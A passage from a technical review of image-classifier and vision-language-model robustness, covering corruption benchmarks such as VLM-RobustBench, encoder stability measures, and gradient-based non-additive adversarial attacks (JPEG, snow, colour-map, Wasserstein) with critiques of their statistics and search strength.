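| Colour inversion | Inverts all pixels | 10.1 |
| Pixelation | Replaces detail with large blocks | 9.4 |
| Shot noise | Adds grain that depends on brightness | 8.5 |
| Glass blur | Scrambles and smooths nearby pixels | 5.7 |
| Darkening | Multiplies brightness by 0.1 | 1.6 |

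Most low-severity corruptions did little harm. Models lost one point or less in 304 of the 378 pairings of a model with an operation. The main exception was glass blur, which at low severity lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, five times as much as darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness. The largest losses for single models were 33.9 points for the larger Molmo2 model under upsampling and 28.8 points for a mid-sized InternVL model under elastic distortion.

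The average loss of 1.6 points under darkening is more credible than the 3.99 points that the breakdown by family gives for the Qwen models under what appears to be the same operation. Only about 3.1% of the Qwen models' answers changed from right to wrong, and their accuracy cannot fall by more than that share.

Saxena and colleagues describe current models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile" and recommend training on resampled and warped images. They suspect, but did not test, that the weakness comes from the vision transformers that process images in most of these models. A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches, and scrambled or resampled pixels may produce patches unlike any in its training data.

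Upsampling's effect on performance is puzzling, since enlarging a picture removes nothing from it. Saxena and colleagues attribute the drop to interpolation artefacts, but their parameter list gives only the scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, not whether the enlarged pictures are cropped. If they are cropped to their original size, the strongest setting would keep only 1/36 of the scene, and the models would fail because the relevant object was gone. The two explanations have different implications for training.

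Some other losses may come from the answer key rather than from model mistakes. A vertical flip swaps "above" and "below", a horizontal flip swaps "left" and "right", and colour inversion changes the right answer to any question about colour. Because these corruptions do not always preserve labels and Saxena and colleagues kept the original answer key throughout, a model that correctly describes the flipped picture can be marked wrong. They report no test of whether people could still answer the questions from the damaged images.

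Two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering lost more points on MMBench under the strongest upsampling (29.5 and 30.8) than the direct-answer versions of the same sizes (26.3 and 30.2). Larger models were not consistently more robust either, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had the smallest worst-case loss of all nine models. The benchmark does not include the largest commercial models.

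### How much of the picture's value is lost

Vision-language models can answer some questions without seeing the image, because the text gives the answer away. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran each model with the images removed. They call the difference between accuracy with clean images and accuracy without images the visual gain, and divide the loss from a corruption by it:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without images).

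The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model answers 90.2% of MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% from the text alone, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Its accuracy falls most under the strongest upsampling, by 30.2 points. The relative corruption error is the share of the visual gain that is lost, in this case 30.2/48.2, or about 63%. The average over all 133 settings is only 5.2%, a loss of about 2.5 points.

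The ratio becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gains only 7.1 points from the images, and upsampling and elastic distortion each lower its score by 7.4 points. The relative error therefore exceeds 100%, and Saxena and colleagues call these corruptions "truly adversarial". But the difference between 7.4 and 7.1 points is fewer than two of the 532 questions.

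They also report an mCE in the style of ImageNet-C, with Gemma 3 as the reference on MMBench. This mCE gives little information beyond clean accuracy. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model has the best score, 62.9%. Its error rate on clean images is 9.3% and Gemma's is 14.7%, a ratio of 63%. For every model in the comparison, the mCE is within about seven percentage points of the ratio of the model's clean error rate to Gemma's.

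### What 869 questions can show

The same 869 MMBench questions serve for the clean and the damaged images, so the sampling error of a loss depends on how many answers change. Let a be the share of questions that go from right to wrong, b the share that go from wrong to right, and n the number of questions. The loss is a − b, and its standard error is

√[ (a + b − (a − b)²) / n ].

Under mild glass blur, 10.6% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers go from right to wrong. Accuracy falls by 8.2 points, so about 2.4% of answers must go from wrong to right. The standard error of this loss is 1.2 points, so the 95% margin is about ±2.3 points. For the 30.2-point loss under upsampling, the margin is about ±3.4 points. If we treat the visual gain as exact, the relative corruption error for upsampling, reported as 63%, could be between about 56% and 70%.

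Therefore, only the large losses are well established. Strong JPEG compression lowers the Qwen models' scores by an average of 0.31 points, which is fewer than three questions. Averaging over nine models reduces the sampling error less than averaging over nine independent samples would, because all nine models answer the same questions.

As evidence that visual severity is a poor guide to difficulty, Saxena and colleagues report that the loss did not grow consistently from low to mid to high severity in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that sampling variance cannot explain these violations because the random seeds are fixed. Fixed seeds remove the variation between random draws of a corruption, but a different sample of questions could still change the order. If a corruption had no effect at any severity, its three losses would fall in a random order, and five of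 the six possible orders would count as violations. Glass blur is stronger evidence, since its loss was largest at low severity and smallest at high severity in both the Qwen and the InternVL family.

### Image encoders under nine perturbations

Testing the image-processing part of such systems separately removes the influence of the question text. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied six image encoders, four from OpenAI's CLIP family and two from Meta's DINOv2 family. An encoder converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a classifier or another program can use. These embeddings have a Euclidean length of 1, so they lie on a sphere.

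Liu and colleagues measure how far a perturbation spreads the embeddings of one image:

1. Take five evenly spaced settings of the perturbation, such as five JPEG qualities.
2. Compute the embedding of the original image and of each perturbed version.
3. Find the smallest ball that contains all these embeddings.
4. Record its radius, which they call the DivergenceRadius.

The radius is 0 if the embedding never moves and 1 if the embeddings cancel out when added together. It needs no labels, and it depends on the most extreme settings, not the average one. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle are as spread out as three points can be, and their enclosing ball has radius 1. A simpler measure that used only the two embeddings furthest apart would give 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 (using the cosine of the angle between them).

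Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for a CLIP encoder and 0.038 for a DINOv2 encoder with the same architecture. Under defocus blur, the CLIP encoder had the smaller radius, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoders are generally not robust. However, a radius of 0.1 has no obvious meaning by itself, so the effect on classification is easier to interpret.

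They measured that effect for two systems. The first matched CLIP embeddings with the text of the class names, without further training. The second added a trained layer to the largest DINOv2 encoder. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on ImageNet and on Food101, a collection of food photographs.

| Perturbation | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
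|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Elastic distortion (a warp) | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Glass blur reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 59.0%, a relative drop of about 14%. DINOv2 started at 86.6% and lost less under every perturbation on ImageNet, but its encoder may not be the only reason, because it also had a layer trained on labelled images.

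Across the nine perturbations, the average radius and the loss of accuracy were closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.89 and 0.94. The match was not exact, since CLIP's radius was largest under defocus blur but glass blur reduced accuracy more.

Liu and colleagues also found that, within the CLIP family, vision transformers had smaller radii than ResNets of similar size under all nine perturbations, including glass blur and elastic distortion. This is some evidence against the suggestion that processing an image in patches makes a model especially fragile to spatial damage, but it does not directly refute it, because they tested encoders alone and with milder settings.

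Their attempt to improve CLIP shows that measuring stability alone can be misleading. They trained the encoder to give an image and its JPEG-compressed version similar embeddings. When this was the only goal, the radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16%, close to guessing among a thousand classes, because the encoder had become stable by losing the distinctions between images. When they also trained it to stay close to the original encoder's embeddings, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was almost unchanged at 67.99%.

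### The claim that models are fairly robust

An earlier assessment of vision-language models seems to contradict these results. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) write that such models are "fairly robust to many common corruptions", presumably because their training data contain so many examples. They took this premise from two earlier studies and, because of it, chose to test seven corruptions already known to cause more trouble: four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow.

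On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, the model LLaVA-NeXT named the main object correctly in 94.1% of the clean images and an average of 87.3% of the corrupted ones. Its accuracy was 83.0% under Gaussian noise but 92.9% under snow. An older model, BLIP-2, scored 38.0% on clean images and 38.2% on corrupted ones.

BLIP-2 is hardly the more robust model in any useful sense. Chandhok and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to measure how much information was available at each stage. A classifier on the output of BLIP-2's image encoder reached 98.0% on clean images and 95.2% on corrupted ones. The encoder's output identified the objects and was affected by the corruptions, but most of that information never reached the text answer. Visual gain addresses the same problem, since a model that makes little use of an image can't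 get much worse when the image is corrupted.

The premise is also compatible with the newer results. In VLM-RobustBench, about 80% of the combinations at low severity lower performance by one point or less, so "fairly robust to many" is accurate for mild corruptions. At high severity, the share falls to 25%.

### Noise compared with the other families

Comparisons within a single benchmark avoid some of the problems in the 2017 survey's comparison, but they do not produce a consistent ranking.

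In VLM-RobustBench, strong shot noise lowered scores by 8.5 points on average, far less than upsampling or elastic distortion. Those two operations account for 27 of the 58 combinations of model and setting that lowered MMBench scores by more than ten points. Some other warps did less damage. Rotation by 30 degrees, strong shearing and strong perspective changes each lowered scores by less on average than a vertical flip, which lowered them by 10.3 points. Among the operations that leave objects roughly in place, zoom blur, solarisation and pixelation did more damage than shot noise, and darkening did much less. The ranking also varied with the model. Shot noise lowered scores by 12.9 points for Gemma and 5.1 for the Qwen models.

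In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise lowered CLIP's score on ImageNet by 2.4 points. The seven other perturbations that are not warps lowered it by an average of 4.8 points, and elastic distortion, which is a warp, lowered it by 4.9. The difference was much smaller on Food101, where noise lowered the score by 5.4 points, the seven others by an average of 6.4, and elastic distortion by 4.8.

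Chandhok and colleagues found the opposite order. The four kinds of noise lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score by an average of 8.9 points, while snow and the two blurs lowered it by 4.0. Their set contains no warps. Noise was therefore relatively mild in one benchmark, in the middle in another and the most harmful family in the third.

### Why severity levels are not equal

These studies differ in their models, their tasks and the strengths of their corruptions. A severity level ranks the settings of one operation, but it does not put noise, fog and darkening on a common scale, because the designers choose each range separately. Saxena and colleagues calibrated their levels so that the damage looked progressively worse within each operation. Their "high" darkening and "high" pixelation are the strongest settings of each operation, but they need not be equally severe.

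Corruptions can differ greatly in how much information they destroy. Multiplying the brightness by 0.1 makes a picture very dark, but multiplying it by ten afterwards restores the picture, apart from rounding errors. An 8-bit image keeps about 26 levels of brightness after this darkening, which is often enough to recognise an object. Pixelation to a fifth of the original width and height leaves one value for every 25 pixels, and no later operation can recover the lost detail.

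Even among types of noise, the same severity label can mean different strengths. The strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If its shot noise follows the ImageNet-C recipe, the strongest setting has a standard deviation of √(0.5/5), or about 0.32, at medium brightness. Shot noise is among the five most harmful high-severity operations on MMBench for three of the nine models, while Gaussian noise is for none, probably because the shot noise is about three times as strong.

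The choice of range can also change how noise compares with the other families. In the public code for ImageNet-C, the five levels of Gaussian noise have standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38. Liu and colleagues went only up to 0.10, between the first and second of those levels, but their brightness range of 0.1 to 0.5 covers all five ImageNet-C levels. A wider noise range would have increased the loss from noise and could have changed its rank. The DivergenceRadius also depends on the range, since adding settings can never make the enclosing ball smaller.

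Glass blur may behave strangely because of how its levels were set. In ImageNet-C, the operation smooths the image, randomly swaps nearby pixels and smooths the image again, and the higher levels also change the distance or number of swaps. Saxena and colleagues list only the width of the smoothing as changing, from 0.5 to 1.3. If the swaps stay the same, more smoothing hides the scrambled pixels, so the "low" setting leaves the roughest texture. The results would then show that models find scrambled texture harder than smooth blur, and the low, mid and high labels would be in the wrong order.

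Designers could match severities in several ways, each with a drawback. Matching L2 norms would exaggerate the severity of darkening. Matching the error rate of a reference network, as Mintun and colleagues did for their set as a whole, makes the result depend on that network's weaknesses. The same problem affects mCE. In VLM-RobustBench, noise has the lowest average mCE of any category on MMBench, which Saxena and colleagues interpret as the best relative robustness. But Gemma, the reference, does unusually badly under shot noise, which lowers the other models' mCE. Matching by human accuracy would avoid this dependence, but people would have to label the damaged images at every severity.

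## Searching for the worst colour change, compression error or weather

Corruption benchmarks draw each fog pattern or blur at random, so they can miss a rare setting that fools the network. Several groups have therefore used gradients to search for the worst settings of compression, weather, colour and the movement of brightness between pixels. These searches often cut the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to a few per cent, even where random settings of the same perturbation do little harm.

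### Turning an operation into a search

A worst-case test of a non-additive family takes four steps:

1. Write the changed image as a function T_r(x) whose output varies smoothly with the parameters r.
2. Limit the parameters, for example by letting each one move by at most ε.
3. Run projected gradient descent on r within the limit, from a random start.
4. Show the resulting images to people, to check that they would still give the original labels.

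The limit in step 2 is often an Lp norm, but it applies to parameters such as snowflake intensities, not to pixel differences.

Checking labels matters more in a worst-case search than in a random test. A setting that hides the object also raises the loss, so the search will move towards it if the limits allow.

### Two parameters and a linear classifier

A toy example shows how far random draws and the worst point can differ. Take an image of four pixels, x = (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2), and a linear classifier with the score

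s(x) = 4x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2x₄ − 2.5.

It answers "whale" if the score is positive and "turtle" otherwise. The image scores 0.5, and "whale" is correct. The operation multiplies the contrast around mid-grey by c and adds b to the brightness of every pixel:

T(x) = c(x − 0.5) + 0.5 + b,

where c lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. Substituting this into the score gives

s(T(x)) = 2c + 2b − 1.5.

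The gradient with respect to (c, b) is (2, 2), so the search lowers both parameters. If it moves each by 0.05 per step, b reaches its limit after two steps and c after four. At these limits (c = 0.8, b = −0.1), the score is −0.1 and the classifier outputs "turtle".

Errors occur only where c + b is below 0.75. This region is a triangle in the corner of the permitted rectangle and fills 1/64 of its area. The network therefore classifies the image correctly on 98.4% of uniform random draws, although its worst-case accuracy on this image is zero. Ten draws have about a 15% chance of finding an error, and a hundred draws have about a 79% chance.

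This classifier fails at the worst setting, which darkens every pixel by 20% and changes pixels by at most 0.16. Additive noise can reverse the answer with a much smaller change, just over 0.0625 per pixel, because it can push each pixel in whichever direction is harmful.

The gap between random and worst settings grows with the number of parameters. Suppose each of k parameters can raise or lower the score by up to one unit. The worst setting shifts the score by k units, while a random setting typically shifts it by about √(k/3) units because the parameters' effects mostly cancel out. With two parameters, these shifts are 2 and 0.8 units, and with 10,000 parameters, they are 10,000 and 58 units.

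### Operations without a useful gradient

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. The edge of a black rectangle causes the same problem, because the image stays the same until the edge has moved far enough to turn another row of pixels black.

One remedy is to replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation. For JPEG, Shin and Song proposed in 2017 adding (z − round(z))³ to round(z). The sum differs from round(z) by at most 0.125, but its slope is positive everywhere except at whole numbers. For hue and saturation, Laidlaw and Feizi replaced the usual cone-shaped colour space with a hexagonal pyramid. After the search, the attacker should apply the exact operation with the parameters found, to confirm that the error does not depend on the approximation.

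If no smooth approximation is available, the attacker can try many settings of the perturbation and compare the network's outputs. A grid search is enough for one or two parameters, and the random walk of Fawzi and Frossard uses only the network's confidences. The attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing each parameter slightly in turn, but this takes at least one run of the network per parameter.

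Many attacks pick random values for the parameters that are hard to optimise, then optimise the rest. For example, a snow attack can scatter flakes at random positions and then adjust their brightness. This finds a harmful brightness for those positions, but other positions may be more harmful.

### JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor in 2019

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built four differentiable attacks to test networks on perturbations absent from training.

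A JPEG encoder converts the colours, cuts the image into small blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, called a coefficient, to save space. The JPEG attack lets the search change every coefficient by up to a fixed amount, then rounds the results and converts them back into pixels.

The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with a coarse grid of values. The algorithm gives the centre of each square the average of its corners plus a random offset, does the same for the midpoints of the edges, and repeats this on smaller and smaller squares. The attack optimises the numbers that ordinary fog generators draw at random. The limit applies to these numbers, so the attack can change where the fog gathers, but the result is still a diamond-square pattern.

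The snow attack covers parts of the image with small flakes at random positions. The search adjusts the flakes' intensity and direction within a limit. Kang and colleagues drew the intensities from an exponential distribution, which they describe as essential to making the attack fast and differentiable.

**Gabor noise** consists of many Gabor kernels scattered across the image. Each kernel is a short striped ripple that fades with distance from its centre. The search adjusts properties such as the ripples' orientation and bandwidth, again within a limit.

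The JPEG attack adds numbers to an image's JPEG coefficients rather than choosing a quality setting. Before rounding, the conversion from pixels to coefficients is linear, so adding a number to a coefficient is the same as adding a faint wave pattern to the pixels. The attack is therefore roughly additive noise, with a budget that limits the wave patterns instead of the changes to individual pixels.

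For each attack, Kang and colleagues selected six sizes between a minimum and a maximum. At the minimum, a network trained against the attack was almost as accurate on attacked images as an ordinary network was on clean ones. The maximum was the size at which the trained network's accuracy fell below 25% or the images confused people. The search took 200 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies may be somewhat too high.

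They report accuracy as a ratio to the accuracy of specially trained networks, so the figures here are converted back to plain accuracy. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 94.2% of clean images correctly. Averaged over the six sizes, its accuracy was about 12% under Fog, 8% under Snow, 3% under Gabor and 1% under JPEG.

Kang and colleagues also compared random and optimised versions of their attacks in a set of example pictures. The random versions had little effect on the classifier, while the optimised ones produced confident errors. In the snow pictures, the search made the flakes fainter, yet the light optimised snowfall did more damage than the heavy random one, so the search did not cause the errors merely by covering more of the object. But the pictures do not show how often this happens, and the figures for random draws come from a later edition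 of the paper.

### The 2023 revision

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues enlarged the set to 19 attacks in the October 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They count 18 as new, including the four from 2019, and adapted the other, Elastic, from earlier work. Eight attacks form the core of the benchmark: JPEG, Snow, Gabor, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Fog moved to the eleven extra attacks.

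The revision changed two of the original attacks. Snow now optimises only the intensity of individual flakes. Gabor now optimises the sparse array that determines where ripples appear and how strong they are, instead of the shape of the ripples. The medium limits are 3/255 for JPEG, 0.5 for Fog and 0.04 for Gabor, all in L∞, and 15 in L2 for Snow. The table describes the other fifteen attacks, with medium limits in L∞ unless marked otherwise.

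| Attack | What it does to the image | What the search adjusts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Overlays rings like wood grain | Inputs to the wave function that draws the rings | 0.05 |
| Glitch | Greys the image and cuts it into horizontal bars | Shift of the colour channels in each bar | 0.05 |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays randomly coloured polygons | Fill colours and brightness of the borders | 0.1 |
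| Pixel | Averages the colour within blocks | Degree of pixelation of each block | 5 (L2) |
| Elastic | Warps the image smoothly | Displacement of each pixel | 0.25 (L2) |
| Blur | Blends in a blurred copy | Share of the copy at each pixel | 0.3 |
| Edge | Adds noise to the outlines of objects | Value of each outline pixel | 0.1 |
| FBM | Overlays layers of cloudy noise | Vectors that generate the noise | 0.06 |
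| HSV | Changes hue, saturation and brightness | Change at each pixel | 0.03 |
| Klotski | Moves blocks of the image | Displacement of each block | 0.1 |
| Mix | Blends in an image from another class | Share of that image at each pixel | 10 (L2) |
| Polkadot | Places randomly coloured circles | Size of each circle | 3 (L2) |
| Prison | Places grey bars across the image | Pixels inside the bars | 0.03 |
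| Texture | Whitens everything except outlines | Degree of whitening at each pixel | 0.03 |
| Whirlpool | Twists regions of the image | Strength of each twist | 40 (L2) |

The set is less uniform than the label "non-Lp" implies. Elastic, Klotski and Whirlpool are geometric warps, and Edge is ordinary additive noise confined to certain pixels. The limits are in different units, so they cannot be compared between rows.

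Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether people could still identify the correct label after an attack. Four people labelled each image from a list of options. Their majority vote was correct for 95.4% of clean images and about 91% of images from the core attacks at medium strength. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, with another 16% of its images marked as corrupted or ambiguous. The labelling study did not include the extra attacks. This omission matters particularly for Mix, because blending in part of another object could give an image two defensible labels.

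### Random and optimised versions of the same attack

The 2023 revision also gives the missing figures. In one experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, first with random perturbation parameters and then with optimised ones. Its accuracy on the clean images was 75.2%. The last column of the table comes from the main benchmark, in which an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on clean images. All values are accuracies in per cent.

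| Attack | Random | Optimised, same 1,000 images | Optimised, main benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel | 74.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Wood | 55.7 | 30.8 | 6.3 |
| Gabor | 47.7 | 30.4 | 0.9 |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 56.4 | 13.2 | 1.6 |

Random snow lowered the network's accuracy by less than half a point, while optimised snow left it almost useless. JPEG and Pixel follow the same pattern. There is no matching figure for fog, but random fog lowered a CLIP classifier's ImageNet accuracy by only 2.4 points in Liu and colleagues' tests, which fits the pictures from 2019.

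Kaleidoscope is different because its random version is nearly as severe as its optimised one, already reducing accuracy to 6.3%. Both versions place the polygons at random, which seems to be enough to cause the errors without a search. People still labelled 93% of the optimised images correctly.

The "random" column uses the random values from which the search starts, and these may not be typical of the family. If the search starts with faint snow, the random version will look milder than a uniform draw from the whole permitted range. The heavy random snowfall in the 2019 pictures suggests that this is not the whole explanation, but the two editions generate snow differently.

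The two optimised columns also disagree, with averages of 13.2% and 1.6%. A smaller budget or a weaker search could explain the higher figure. In a separate test, random versions of the benchmark's attacks left a ResNet-50 at 55.2%, close to the 56.4% here, so the budgets may have been similar and the difference may come from the strength of the search.

Random sampling is a poor substitute for gradients, even with many attempts. Kaufmann and colleagues tried a randomised grid search with 1,000 runs of the network per image, and accuracy stayed at 74.1%. Their gradient search, which takes 80 to 100 steps for the core attacks, reduced it to 7.2%. When an attack has thousands of parameters, their effects cancel out in almost every random setting, as in the calculation above.

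An attacker without access to a network's gradients can use another network's gradients to find perturbations that are more harmful than random ones. Kaufmann and colleagues optimised snow against ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a small network with a different design from the ResNet-50. This snow reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 32.1%, compared with 74.8% for random snow and 3.1% for snow optimised against the ResNet-50 itself.

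Random and optimised tests can rank networks in opposite orders. Kaufmann and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and on random and optimised versions of their own attacks. Networks that did well on ImageNet-C also did well under the random attacks (the correlation between accuracy and mCE is about −0.93). Under the optimised attacks, the networks with the worst ImageNet-C scores did best (about +0.82). The reversal comes from two networks trained against additive noise, which were the last two under the random attacks and the first two under the optimised ones. Six networks are a small sample, but the results show that a test on randomly drawn corruptions cannot replace a worst-case test of similar operations.

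### One colour map for the whole image

Every attack so far gives the search some control over location, such as where fog gathers or which flakes become brighter. ReColorAdv, the colour attack of Laidlaw and Feizi, gives it none, because it replaces each colour with another according to a single map. Two pixels with the same original colour must therefore have the same new colour.

The search chooses a replacement colour for each point on a three-dimensional lattice of colours, and interpolates replacements for the colours in between from the eight surrounding points. In the standard red, green and blue space, each channel may change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the common additive budget. Laidlaw and Feizi obtained stronger attacks and less visible changes in CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour and in which distances roughly match perceived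 differences. They limited changes there to 0.06 per dimension. They describe this as up to 6 units of brightness and 3 units in each colour direction, but by their conversion formula it corresponds to 12 units in each colour direction.

Limiting how far each colour can move is not enough to produce a natural-looking change. With a fine lattice, the search sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore used a coarser lattice for brightness and penalised maps that change neighbouring colours differently. Their CIELUV lattice has 16,384 points, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. Without the penalty, the map could change many pixels almost independently, and the attack would be close to additive noise with a larger budget. The penalty discourages uneven maps but does not forbid them, so the family has no exact boundary.

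After 300 steps of projected gradient descent, the colour-change attack reduced a ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0% in CIELUV colour space and to 5.9% in RGB. Additive noise within 8/255 reduced it to 0.0%. Because both attacks defeat the network almost completely, these results do not show which type of attack is more damaging at comparable strength.

Removing colour from the input did not help. A network that converted every image to greyscale had an accuracy of 88.3% on clean images and 4.1% under the attack. The map can lighten reds and darken greens, so two regions with the same grey value can end up with different ones. This changes the greyscale picture in ways that a single brightness curve could not.

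### Moving brightness between pixels

An image can also change through the movement of brightness from one pixel to another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat brightness as a quantity of sand that the attacker may shovel about. They scale each image so that its values sum to 1, and limit the cost of the shovelling. For two images x and x′, the Wasserstein distance is

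d(x, x′) = min over plans Π of [ sum over i, j of Π_ij C_ij ],

where Π_ij is the amount that the plan moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the cost per unit, which grows with the distance between the pixels. The plan must turn x into x′ exactly. A budget of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel.

This measure ranks perturbations in almost the opposite order to the L∞ norm. Shifting a black-and-white pattern sideways by one pixel is a small change under this measure, because no brightness travels far, but a large one in L∞, because some pixels change from black to white. Turning the whole pattern slightly greyer is a small change in L∞ but can be a large one here, because brightness has to cross the image. The family excludes fog and uniform darkening, which change the total brightness or disappear when the image is rescaled.

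The search also has to bring the image back within the budget after each step. With a Wasserstein limit, this is an optimisation problem whose number of variables grows with the square of the number of pixels. To make it manageable, Wong and colleagues let brightness move only to nearby pixels and added an entropy term, which favours plans that spread brightness over many routes and allows a fast solution by repeated rescaling (Sinkhorn iteration). With a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

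Two later papers improved the method. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) revised the iteration, partly by capping the brightness that any one pixel can receive. Without a cap, a pixel can exceed full brightness, and clipping it afterwards changes the image's total brightness. In the paper's measurements of common perturbations, the Wasserstein distance grew roughly in proportion to the perturbation's strength, while the L2 distance did not. This makes the Wasserstein distance useful for setting comparable severity levels, at least within one type of perturbation.

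*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found a more serious problem, that the fast projection does not use the whole budget. The paper projected an image onto budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, then computed the exact distances with a slower method and found that they were always much smaller than the budgets. The entropy term probably explains this. It makes the algorithm choose a transport plan with unnecessarily long routes, so the calculated distance reaches the limit while the exact distance, which uses the shortest routes for the same change, is still far below it. Every image found is still within the budget, as Wong and colleagues pointed out, but the search misses images closer to the limit that would be more harmful.

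This correction hardly matters for the ordinary classifier, because its 3% accuracy is already close to zero. It matters more for a network that seemed to resist the attack. Wong and colleagues reported that the accuracy of a network certified against L∞ noise fell only from 66% to 61%, but the drop may have been small partly because the attack didn't use its full budget.

### When a weak search makes a network look robust

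Since a failed search does not prove that a network is robust, high accuracy under attack may only reflect a poor search.

Kaufmann and colleagues found a clear example, with additive noise, of a weak search overstating robustness. Their best network on the non-additive benchmark was a large DINOv2 model that had received no adversarial training. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 16.7% with an L∞ budget of 2/255, 15.3% with 4/255 and 14.4% with 8/255. Such a small drop is suspicious, because the largest budget allows every perturbation in the smallest one and many more. They then used stronger searches from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that adjusts its own step size. The first reduced the model's accuracy to 1% or less, and adding a second, which targets particular wrong classes, reduced it to 0.0% for every budget. The stronger searches lowered the accuracy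 of a ResNet-50 trained against noise much less, from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255.

This casts doubt on the DINOv2 model's leading score of 27.7% on the eight core attacks, because that score also comes from projected gradient descent. Its accuracy was 46.2% under Kaleidoscope and 42.6% under Elastic. A stronger search might reduce both, and the same step-size methods should be adaptable because the parameters have Lp limits. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend AutoAttack for future comparisons but report it only for additive noise.

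A search can give stable results without finding the worst perturbation, because it may get stuck for the same reason every time. Kang and colleagues repeated their attacks with 50 steps instead of 200 and found only minor differences, which suggests that more steps would not help much. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their benchmark with five random seeds, and the average accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points or less. Comparing different kinds of search is more informative than these checks, as is raising the perturbation budget until accuracy collapses. If accuracy does not collapse even when people can no longer recognise the images, the search is probably failing.

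Testing only a narrow range of budgets can mislead in the same way. Kang and colleagues took a network trained against L2 noise and tested it on elastic warps. It appeared to resist small warps well, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

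## Whether training against additive noise protects against other perturbations

Kaufmann and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50, and the two trained against additive noise had the highest average accuracy under the optimised attacks. Training against noise can therefore protect a network from perturbations that were not used in training, which researchers call unforeseen attacks. How much it protects depends on the norm and budget of the training noise and on the perturbation. It helps little against fog and sometimes does harm.

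### A score relative to direct training

To compare attacks of different strengths, Kang and colleagues measured each network against the best that direct training could do. For an attack A with six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score in their ImageNet-UA benchmark is

UAR(A) = 100 × [ sum over k of Acc(A, ε_k) ] / [ sum over k of ATA(A, ε_k) ].

Acc is the network's accuracy, and ATA is the best accuracy that a ResNet-50 reached at that size after adversarial training against A. A score of 100 therefore means that the network is as robust as one trained directly against A, not that it is perfectly accurate. Directly trained networks average 74.9% over the six sizes of Fog and 59.4% over those of JPEG. A score of 50 thus corresponds to an accuracy of about 37% under Fog and 30% under JPEG.

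The overall ImageNet-UA score is the mean over six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. L∞ and L2 noise do not count towards it, because developers commonly train against them. For example, AugMix is a data augmentation method that mixes randomly altered copies of each training image. A ResNet-50 trained with it has an overall score of

(34.3 + 38.8 + 1.8 + 28.6 + 24.7 + 11.1) / 6 = 23.2,

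compared with 13.2 for the same network without AugMix.

Of the six attacks, L1 is ordinary additive noise and JPEG is close to it. L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot. Elastic is a geometric warp. On the other three attacks, Fog, Snow and Gabor, AugMix roughly doubled the score without using noise or adversarial examples in training.

### Forty-eight networks and eight attacks

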